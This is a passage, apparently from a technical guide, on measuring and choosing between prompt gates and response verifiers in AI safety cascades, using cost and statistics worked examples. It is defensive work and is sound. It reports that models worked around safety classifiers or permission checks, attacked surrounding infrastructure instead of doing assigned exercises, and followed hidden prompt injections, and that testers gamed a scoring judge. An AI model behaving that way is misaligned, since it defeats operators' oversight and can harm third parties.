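In the first test, the verifier is perfect but still reads only the drafts that the gate sends it. It stops the 27 drafts it used to pass, but 73 harmful responses remain. When most failures remain, the usual reason is that the gate missed the prompts and never sent them to the verifier, as in this example. Timeouts and ignored flags can have the same effect, so the operator should check the sorted counts.

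In the second test, a perfect gate flags all 62 prompts that the real gate missed. Their drafts now go to the real verifier, which checked every draft during the test, so its verdicts on them are already recorded. Suppose it flagged 37 and passed 25. Enforcing those 37 stops would leave 63 harmful responses.

| Change | Harmful responses remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Perfect verifier, same gate | 73 |
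| Perfect gate, same verifier | 63 |
| Both perfect | 11 |

The two improvements prevent 27 and 37 harmful responses when made separately, or 64 in total, but they prevent 89 when made together. The other 25 are drafts that the gate does not send to the verifier and that the verifier would pass if it received them. An operator who tests only one improvement at a time will underestimate their combined effect.

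No real gate is perfect, but the operator of a prompt cascade can reduce harm as much as a perfect gate would by sending every draft to the existing verifier. The verifier then checks the 62 drafts it had been missing, which again leaves 63 harmful responses. This takes more computing, and the verifier will also wrongly flag some legitimate drafts that it didn't check before.

If the gate blocks what it flags and the verifier reads everything else, a perfect verifier would stop all the harm except what comes from timeouts and ignored flags. A perfect gate would also stop nearly all of it. It would miss only harmful drafts written for acceptable prompts, like the suggestion to steal a tiger from a zoo, because the correct verdict on such a prompt is "safe". In this arrangement, the two tests do little to show which detector to improve, so the operator should also try real candidate replacements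 for each.

As with thresholds, the operator can usually calculate these results from stored data. But if one verdict affects later requests, for example because the system closes an account after three flags, the operator has to rerun the whole sequence with the replaced verdicts.

### Why switching a detector off can mislead

Many studies measure a detector's value by switching it off and counting the attacks that get through. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed, 16 were tested this way or had parts tested in isolation. But because a detector in a cascade is connected to other rules, the result of switching it off depends on what the system does with the items it would have read.

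The prompt cascade in the million-request example shows the problem. With the verifier on, 58 harmful responses reach users. If the operator switches the verifier off and delivers the drafts it would have read, 400 reach users. If the operator switches it off and blocks every flagged prompt instead, 20 do. The verifier therefore appears to prevent 342 harmful responses in the first comparison and to cause 38 in the second.

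Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured this effect in BARBICAN. The gateway's last stage is a small classifier that receives only borderline prompts, which made up 7,453 of the 25,000 in the test. They switched it off in three ways, then switched it back on and forced it to give the same verdict every time.

| Test of the last stage | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Off, borderline prompts treated as allowed | 674 |
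| Off, borderline prompts left unresolved | 135 |
| Off, built-in fallback used | 12 |
| On, always says "attack" | 12 |
| On, always says "harmless" | 140 |

The two forced verdicts together affected 152 prompts, and no classifier in that position could have changed the outcome for any others. All 152 were attacks, so no classifier could have done better than one that always returned "attack". When the team installed a much stronger classifier, it correctly labelled 202 borderline prompts harmless, but the system still released none of them because of the classifier's position in the pipeline.

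BARBICAN screens inputs, but the same check works for a response verifier. The operator runs the pipeline twice, once with the verifier flagging every draft it reads and once with the verifier passing them all. The verifier can affect only the drafts whose outcome differs between the runs. This is a useful first check because it needs no labels. In the example of 100 harmful responses, a verifier that flags everything leaves the same 73 harmful responses as a perfect one, although it also blocks every legitimate draft it reads.

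### An audit that removed one rule at a time

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, audited a set of rules for an AI agent that handles airline bookings. Before the agent changes a booking, each rule checks the proposed change against the database and blocks it if it breaks the airline's policy. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of its tasks correctly with four of these rules and 29.6% without them. The team then tested five candidate rules together and removed each in turn.

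| Rule | Blocks | Correct blocks | Change in success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy restrictions | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count can't change | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

Success fell only when the cancellation rule was removed, so Reddy and colleagues conclude that this rule accounts for almost all the benefit. The removal results alone are weak evidence for this. Success rose by 4 points without the passenger-count rule, even though that rule was right all nine times. Success also rose by 5 points on tasks where none of the four rules ever blocked anything. That rise is probably chance, so changes of 2 to 6 points could easily be chance too.

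The cancellation rule made 161 correct blocks and no wrong ones, while the baggage rule was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. An operator who measured only success across the whole set would have missed this and kept the baggage rule. Of the 31 extra successes, 25 came on tasks where a rule had blocked something, which is good evidence that the rules caused the improvement.

### How many missed attacks a test needs

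A strong gate leaves few missed attacks for measuring the verifier. In the million-request example, 1,000 attacks yield only 20 harmful drafts. If the verifier catches 10 of those drafts, its measured recall on missed attacks is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The verifier also refuses 989 legitimate requests. That is about 183 legitimate requests refused for each harmful response stopped if recall is 27%, and about 68 if it is 73%.

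The table shows how slowly the interval narrows if the verifier catches half the drafts. The intervals are calculated with the Clopper–Pearson method, which works for small samples.

| Harmful drafts from missed attacks | 95% interval for recall | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% to 81% | 500 |
| 20 | 27% to 73% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 45% to 55% | 20,000 |

Comparisons between verifiers have the same problem. Suppose a second verifier catches the same 10 drafts and 4 more. If the two were equally good, 4 disagreements would all favour the same verifier about one time in eight, so this isn't strong evidence that the second is better.

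Near-copies provide less information than the same number of independent drafts. Suppose the 20 drafts come from four jailbreak templates, with five drafts each, and the verifier's results on drafts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The sample provides about as much information as 20 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 7, independent drafts. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş grouped near-copies before calculating their intervals, one effect was no longer statistically significant.

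### Collecting more misses

The most efficient way to find more misses is to run the gate alone on a large collection of attacks. The gate doesn't need a draft, so the model has to respond only to the attacks that get through. With the gate in the example, about 1,000 of 20,000 attacks would get through, and about 400 of those would produce harmful drafts.

The operator can get more harmful drafts from the same misses by using a model with less safety training. If that model answers nearly all the missed attacks, the number of harmful drafts rises from 400 to almost 1,000. But many of the extra drafts answer attacks that the live model would have refused, and the verifier may recognize them as harmful more or less easily than the live model's drafts. These results should stay separate from those for the live model.

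Attacks that the gate only just caught can also help estimate the verifier's recall on attacks the gate misses. If the verifier catches 90% of the drafts from attacks with high gate scores but 70% of those from attacks just above the threshold, its recall on attacks below the threshold is probably lower still. This is a useful warning when there are few real misses, but it doesn't replace measuring recall on them.

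Samples chosen for being difficult tend to exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard. Reddy and colleagues measured an improvement of 30.0 points on eight airline tasks rich in the failures the rules were meant to prevent, compared with 12.4 points on all 50 tasks. An operator who samples risky conversations more often should give each one less weight when estimating the overall rate. Conversations selected ten times as often as others should each count a tenth as much.

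Another limit of a fixed collection of attacks is that layered filters can do well on it but much worse when attackers adapt to the layers. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found that the attack success rate on one set of requests rose from 0% to 71% when attackers adapted, a far bigger increase than Thota and colleagues saw.

### When the labels are wrong

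An AI judge's labelling mistakes affect every count in the test. If h is the true share of harmful drafts, s the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives

measured share = h × s + (1 − h) × f

When harm is rare, most of the drafts that a judge labels as harmful are false positives. Behind the gate in the million-request example, 20 of about 989,000 drafts are harmful. A judge with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would correctly label 18 of them as harmful, but it would also mislabel about 9,900 harmless drafts. The measured rate of harm would be almost 500 times the true rate. This problem is far smaller in a test made up of attacks, because harmful drafts are much more common there. On live traffic, people should check every draft that the judge labels as harmful.

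Low recall causes the opposite error. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of customer-service agents has a recall of only about 20%. If that judge flags 10% of cases, the true problem rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's false-positive rate, and if it flags none, the true rate could be almost anything.

The operator can correct the measured share by rearranging the formula:

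h = (measured share − f) ÷ (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the final interval. The sample should be random. People often check only suspicious cases, and the judge's error rates on those may not hold for the rest.

Even a random sample of all drafts can give the wrong correction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that the correction fails if the judge makes more errors on riskier content. Drafts from missed attacks are probably among the hardest to label, so the operator should measure the judge's errors on those drafts in particular.

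Errors that the judge shares with the verifier are especially misleading. Suppose the verifier catches 10 of 20 harmful drafts, and the judge labels those 10 as harmful but only 5 of the other 10. The operator then counts 15 harmful drafts and calculates a recall of 67% instead of 50%. Shared errors are likely if the same model does both jobs, as in Abdulkadir's tuning experiment.

Attackers can also exploit the judge. In the test of Anthropic's prototype, the most successful testers mostly exploited the scoring system rather than getting around the classifiers. Some got high scores with very long answers that contained much technical detail but little help. Sharma and colleagues therefore think many of the high-scoring answers were much less dangerous than their scores implied.

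### Checking that a verifier can do its job

Before using a model to judge drafts, an operator can test it on pairs of texts with a known difference. Mahato did this with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and o4-mini. Mahato wanted to know whether a safeguard had removed dangerous detail from biology answers, so these models were closer to judges that label answers than to verifiers that block drafts.

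Many of the pairs differed by one sentence that added or removed a type of practical detail, such as exact settings or where to buy materials. These sentences used placeholders instead of real biological information. Other pairs tested whether the models noticed wrong or missing answers. Each model scored both texts on several criteria at once, and the relevant score had to change in the right direction. Mahato set the pass marks in advance.

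| | Pass mark | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction overall | at least 90% | 59.4% | 36.1% | 40.6% |
| Right direction on the worst criterion | at least 80% | 21.8% | 0% | 10.3% |
| Verdict reversed when the texts swapped places | at most 10% | 20.1% | 14.2% | 13.4% |

All three failed by a wide margin, so Mahato made no claim about whether the safeguards had removed dangerous content. In an earlier round with the same method, the models usually missed changes in practical detail by giving both texts the same score, and seldom by choosing the wrong one. The placeholders may be part of the reason, because a sentence like "Set [SETTING_ONE] to [VALUE_ONE]" doesn't tell the reader anything dangerous. The results therefore don't show that these models would miss real instructions.

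The way Mahato asked the question also made a large difference. When the models only had to say whether one text had more, less or the same amount of a single named type of detail, they gave the expected answer 79% to 93% of the time. In a later experiment on new answers, this format raised average accuracy from 53% to 72%, still well short of the 90% pass mark. An operator should therefore test a judge with the exact instructions and answer format it will use, and repeat the test after changing either.

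## Deciding whether to add a verifier, improve the gate or do neither

### The break-even calculation

After measuring how much harm gets past the gate and how much of it a verifier would stop, an operator still has to decide whether preventing that harm is worth what the verifier costs. Let N be the number of requests, H the cost of one harmful response, F the number of legitimate requests the verifier would refuse, L the cost of one such refusal, and K the cost of running the verifier and making users wait. The verifier pays for itself if

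N × a × m × c × r × H > F × L + K

In the million-request example, the verifier causes 989 refusals and stops 10 harmful responses. Ignoring K, it is worth adding only if one harmful response does at least 99 times as much damage as one refusal. Behind the gate with 70% recall, the ratio is about 16.

K is easy to forget, but it can exceed the cost of the refusals. Suppose each refusal costs 50 cents in annoyance and lost business, and each check costs 0.02 cents and delays the reply by half a second. The refusals cost about $495 and the checks about $198. The delays add up to 137 hours, which at $5 an hour is another $687. A harmful response would have to cost about $138 to justify the verifier, compared with $49 if the operator counted only refusals. Streaming answers would remove most of the delay, and a cascade could remove much of the computing cost.

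Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, lowers L. If the weaker model's answer harms a legitimate user a fifth as much as a refusal would, the ratio drops from 99 to about 20.

The number of attacks, a, is usually the least certain figure, but the operator may need only a rough estimate. With 100 attacks in a million requests, the verifier would refuse about 990 legitimate requests for each harmful response it stopped. With 10,000 attacks, it would refuse about 10 for each. An operator who would accept 5,000 refusals to prevent one harmful response should add the verifier anywhere in this range, and one who would accept only 5 shouldn't add it. A better estimate of a matters only to operators whose limit is between about 10 and 990.

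### Comparing the verifier with other improvements

Even if a verifier's benefits exceed its costs, another option may be better value. Raising the gate's recall from 95% to 97.5% would also prevent 10 harmful responses, because it halves the number of missed attacks. The cost depends on how the operator raises recall.

| | Harmful responses delivered | Extra legitimate requests refused | Other costs |
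|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 0 | None |
| Add the verifier | 10 | 989 | Checks on 989,000 drafts |
| Lower the gate's threshold | 10 | About 12,000 | None |
| Retrain the gate | 10 | 0 | New data, training and tests |
| Retrain the gate and add the verifier | 5 | 989 | Both of the above |

Lowering the threshold causes about 1,200 refusals for each harmful response it prevents, according to the earlier bell-curve estimate. Retraining looks much better, assuming the new gate reaches 97.5% recall at the same false-positive rate. If retraining costs $20,000 and the verifier costs $1,380 per million requests, as in the example above, the retrained gate becomes cheaper after about 14.5 million requests. Attackers may have found ways around it by then, so the operator should allow for retraining more than once.

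The two improvements prevent some of the same harmful responses. Behind the retrained gate, the verifier stops 5 harmful responses instead of 10, and the break-even ratio doubles to 198. An operator who makes one improvement should therefore repeat the calculation before making the other.

The low ratio behind a weak gate can also mislead, because improving the gate may prevent more harmful responses than adding a verifier. Behind the 70% gate, the verifier refuses only 16 legitimate users for each harmful response it stops, but it would stop only 60 of the 120 harmful responses. Replacing that gate with the 95% gate, at the same false-positive rate, would prevent 100.

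The operator could also change the model's behaviour. If the model answered 20% of missed attacks instead of 40%, that would also prevent 10 harmful responses. The cheapest way to try this is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the Claude.ai chatbot improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

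More safety training can also work, but it may make the model refuse more harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol handled 94.3% of severe requests safely and refused 1.1% of harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of severe requests safely but refused 2.2% of harmless ones. Operators who rent a closed model, for whom Thota and colleagues designed their verifier, can't do this training.

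### When one success could be catastrophic

A second check is worth adding for help with biological weapons under almost any reasonable estimates. OpenAI reports a test in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, compared the two models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

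Suppose one biology question in 10,000 is dangerous. Switching from Sol to Astra would then mean about 2,200 extra refusals for each additional dangerous request refused. At 50 cents a refusal, that is about $1,100. Even if only one in 100,000 of those dangerous requests would have led to an attack, preventing an attack this way would cost about $110 million, and a serious epidemic costs far more. Thousands of extra refusals for each additional dangerous request refused can therefore be acceptable when the harm is this severe. The test compared whole systems, though, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from a verifier.

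In this case it also makes more sense to count campaigns than individual responses. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects someone trying to make a weapon to need repeated, tailored help over several steps. Suppose an attacker needs answers to five questions, and each has a 50% chance of getting through. If the chances are independent and the attacker can't retry, all five get through about 3% of the time. A verifier that halves each chance reduces this to about 0.1%, which is 32 times lower.

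A universal jailbreak would remove most of that advantage, because a method that works for one question would probably work for the other four. Retries would also reduce the advantage. The operator should therefore test whether attackers can complete a whole task, as Anthropic did with its sets of eight questions, and limit retries by acting against accounts.

The refusals fall mostly on specialists. OpenAI tested its cyber safeguards on legitimate defensive work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a security flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these exploit tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted users. A verifier that refuses only 0.1% of all traffic can still make the product nearly useless for one profession, so an operator serving such specialists should budget for vetting users as well as for detectors.

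### A general chat service with a strong gate

Suppose a general chat service has the gate with 99% recall and a model that refuses 91.5% of the attacks the gate misses, matching Astra's rate on cyber jailbreaks. Fewer than one request in a million would get past the gate and produce a harmful draft. A verifier with r = 50% would refuse about 2,300 legitimate requests for each harmful response it stopped. If the typical harm is an insult or instructions for a bad prank, the operator should leave the verifier out.

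Better models are making this case more common. On a fixed set of jailbreaks asking for moderately violent content, Sol refused 21.6% and Astra refused 94.7%, so Astra's share of unsafe answers was about one-fifteenth of Sol's. The real improvement is probably smaller because OpenAI's attackers had written these prompts to break its earlier models, although half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training.

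But c can also rise with a new model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did. An operator who decided against a verifier should therefore measure c again after switching models.

Artificial Analysis advises operators to lean towards whichever error does them less harm. It tolerates a few missed unsafe cases in consumer chat and creative tools, and accepts more false alarms in clinical tools and child safety. It also notes that input checks can often run alongside the model without delaying the answer, but output checks may force the operator to hold text back. In that case, a gate delays the user less than a verifier, even if both use the same amount of computing.

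The operator may not need to improve the gate either. If a million requests produce 20 harmful responses and each response does $10 of harm, the total harm is $200, and an improvement that costs more than that is not worth buying. If a few subjects, such as suicide, carry severe risks, the operator can run the verifier only on those subjects.

### When the prompt is innocent

The headroom formula so far has counted only harm that starts with a harmful prompt. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a media generator that receives a harmless prompt and still produces an inappropriate image or video. An AI agent can go wrong in a similar way if a web page or an email that it reads contains hidden instructions. For these systems,

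headroom = a × m × c + u

where u is the share of all requests that have an innocent prompt, pass the gate and still produce something harmful.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the legitimate requests that pass the gate in the million-request example leads to a harmful draft. That adds about 99 harmful drafts to the 20 from missed attacks. A verifier that catches half of the total stops about 60 and refuses 17 legitimate requests for each harmful response it stops. Raising the gate's recall to 97.5% would prevent only 10, and even a gate that caught every attack would leave the other 99. The gate's score on attack prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether this operator needs a verifier.

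The verifier may also catch more than half of these drafts. Nobody wrote the prompts to fool a detector, so they contain no pretext that would mislead a verifier that reads them.

Agents can cause harm even without hidden instructions. OpenAI simulated 50,319 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, in 42 of them, or about one in 1,200. Anthropic saw Mythos 5.1 work around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored completions, usually to finish the user's task. Not all of these cases would have harmed anyone, but they suggest u can be large compared with the headroom from attacks.

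Another OpenAI test gave agents very hard cybersecurity exercises. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the assigned task in 56% of tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. A prompt gate would have checked only the assigned exercise.

To catch hidden instructions, the operator can extend the gate to check documents and search results. How much that helps depends on how often the agent encounters hostile text. In OpenAI's automated tests, these attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% against Astra. If the attempts were independent, an Astra agent that encountered 100 of them would have a 19% chance of following at least one.

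A verifier for an agent has to read its actions as well as its final answer, since an agent can delete a folder and then write a summary that looks harmless. OpenAI's monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the agent works and can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. An operator could let the agent read and draft freely but hold payments, deletions and outgoing emails until the verifier approves them.

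### Measurements that favour one option

| What the operator finds | What it favours | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier catches much of what the gate misses | Verifier | Run it on harmful drafts from missed attacks |
| Innocent prompts lead to harmful outputs | Verifier | Have people review outputs from legitimate requests |
| The gate refuses too many legitimate users | Verifier, with a looser gate | Search both thresholds together |
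| Most missed attacks score just below the gate's threshold | Gate | Plot the gate's scores for missed attacks |
| Most missed attacks are of one kind | Gate | Sort the misses by type, retrain, and test on new attacks of that type |
| The verifier catches few of the gate's misses despite high overall recall | Gate, or a different verifier | Compare the two recall figures |
| Users can't wait, and even part of an answer is dangerous | Gate | Measure the delay and the text that gets out before a stop |
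| The model refuses nearly all missed attacks | Neither | Run the missed attacks through the live model |

To measure F, the operator can run a shadow deployment, as Cunningham and colleagues did, and have people review what the verifier would have refused. This also shows which users the verifier would affect.

If the findings conflict, the operator can put each option's numbers into the break-even formula. The substitution tests in the previous section show how much a perfect gate or verifier would prevent, which limits how much either improvement could be worth.

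### What the large developers do

OpenAI and Anthropic check both prompts and responses, at least for the most dangerous subjects. The break-even calculation doesn't cover one of the reasons they give for this.

For Astra, OpenAI scans messages in all conversations for biological, chemical and cyber risks, using the same kind of topic classifier and slower reasoning model as with GPT-5.4. For higher-risk uses, it adds classifiers that read the model's activations. The system pauses the stream only if these suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, so other answers aren't delayed. A separate check then either blocks the paused answer or lets it continue.

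OpenAI says one purpose of this monitoring is to add an extra layer of defence. It also uses the monitor to block help that the model's own training allows, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus. Verified researchers can get some of this help through special access programmes. A separate detector makes that fairly simple, because the operator can apply different rules to different users without training a different model for each group. For some operators, this flexibility may be a better reason to have a verifier than catching attacks.

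OpenAI also trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is meant to reduce correlated misses, but separate training alone doesn't guarantee that the model and the classifiers will make different mistakes.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company checks the whole exchange because some jailbreaks exploited the separate input and output classifiers by linking the two.

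Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and accepts that its classifiers will block some benign uses. In the formula, it put H higher for the more capable model and accepted a larger F. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users.

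The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic give mostly concern weapons and cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence that a shopping assistant needs the same layers. OpenAI switches off its system-level safeguards for its broader safety tests because it wants the model's own behaviour to meet its standards.

### Is a second layer worth having as insurance?

Supporters of a second layer argue that the break-even calculation leaves out the layer's main benefit. The gate's miss rate is an average over known attacks, and a new technique could suddenly get nearly every attack past the gate. Suppose that happens in one week out of 20. In that week, a million requests would produce 400 harmful drafts instead of 20, and a verifier with r = 50% would stop 200 of them. Averaged over all weeks, the verifier would stop 19.5 harmful responses per million requests instead of 10, and the break-even ratio would fall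 from 99 to about 51.

OpenAI's experience gives this argument some support. Using automated searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits despite the model's much stronger training. It then added protections against them. Four outside testing companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type.

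Anthropic learned a similar lesson when models in its test environments attacked real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company admits that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense" where it needed several. The case shows how badly things can go when the only protection fails, but because that protection was the configuration of the environment, it isn't evidence of how well two chat filters would work together.

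Critics can reply that the verifier may fail when the operator needs it. If the new technique also gets past the verifier, the verifier stops nothing in the bad weeks, and its average falls to 9.5. The measurements in earlier sections make this a serious possibility. OpenAI's moderation service caught about 3% of its own misses in two studies, and in the Jev study a retuned gate did nearly as well as a gate with a verifier.

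Meanwhile, the refusals happen every week. OpenAI warns that Astra's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity. An operator who accepts these disruptions from a poor verifier may also feel safe enough to neglect the gate.

A second layer also can't help with traffic it doesn't cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. If a gate and a verifier depend on the same setting, one mistake can switch off both. The operator should deploy them separately and regularly send each a test message it should block.

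The critics are probably right about a general-purpose detector that checks both prompts and responses for ordinary harms. The insurance argument is much stronger when the harm is severe and the verifier has different training from the gate and reads something the gate can't. Measuring r on known attacks can't settle the disagreement, which is about attacks nobody has seen yet.

An operator can get some evidence on this by imitating a surprise, much as Kisielewicz and colleagues did. This means leaving the same kind of attack out of the training of both the gate and the verifier, then measuring what share of the resulting harmful drafts the verifier catches. The operator can repeat this for several kinds of attack and use the average in the calculation for the bad weeks. With the other numbers unchanged, a verifier that caught 30% of those drafts would stop 15.5 harmful responses per million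 requests on average, and the break-even ratio would be about 64.
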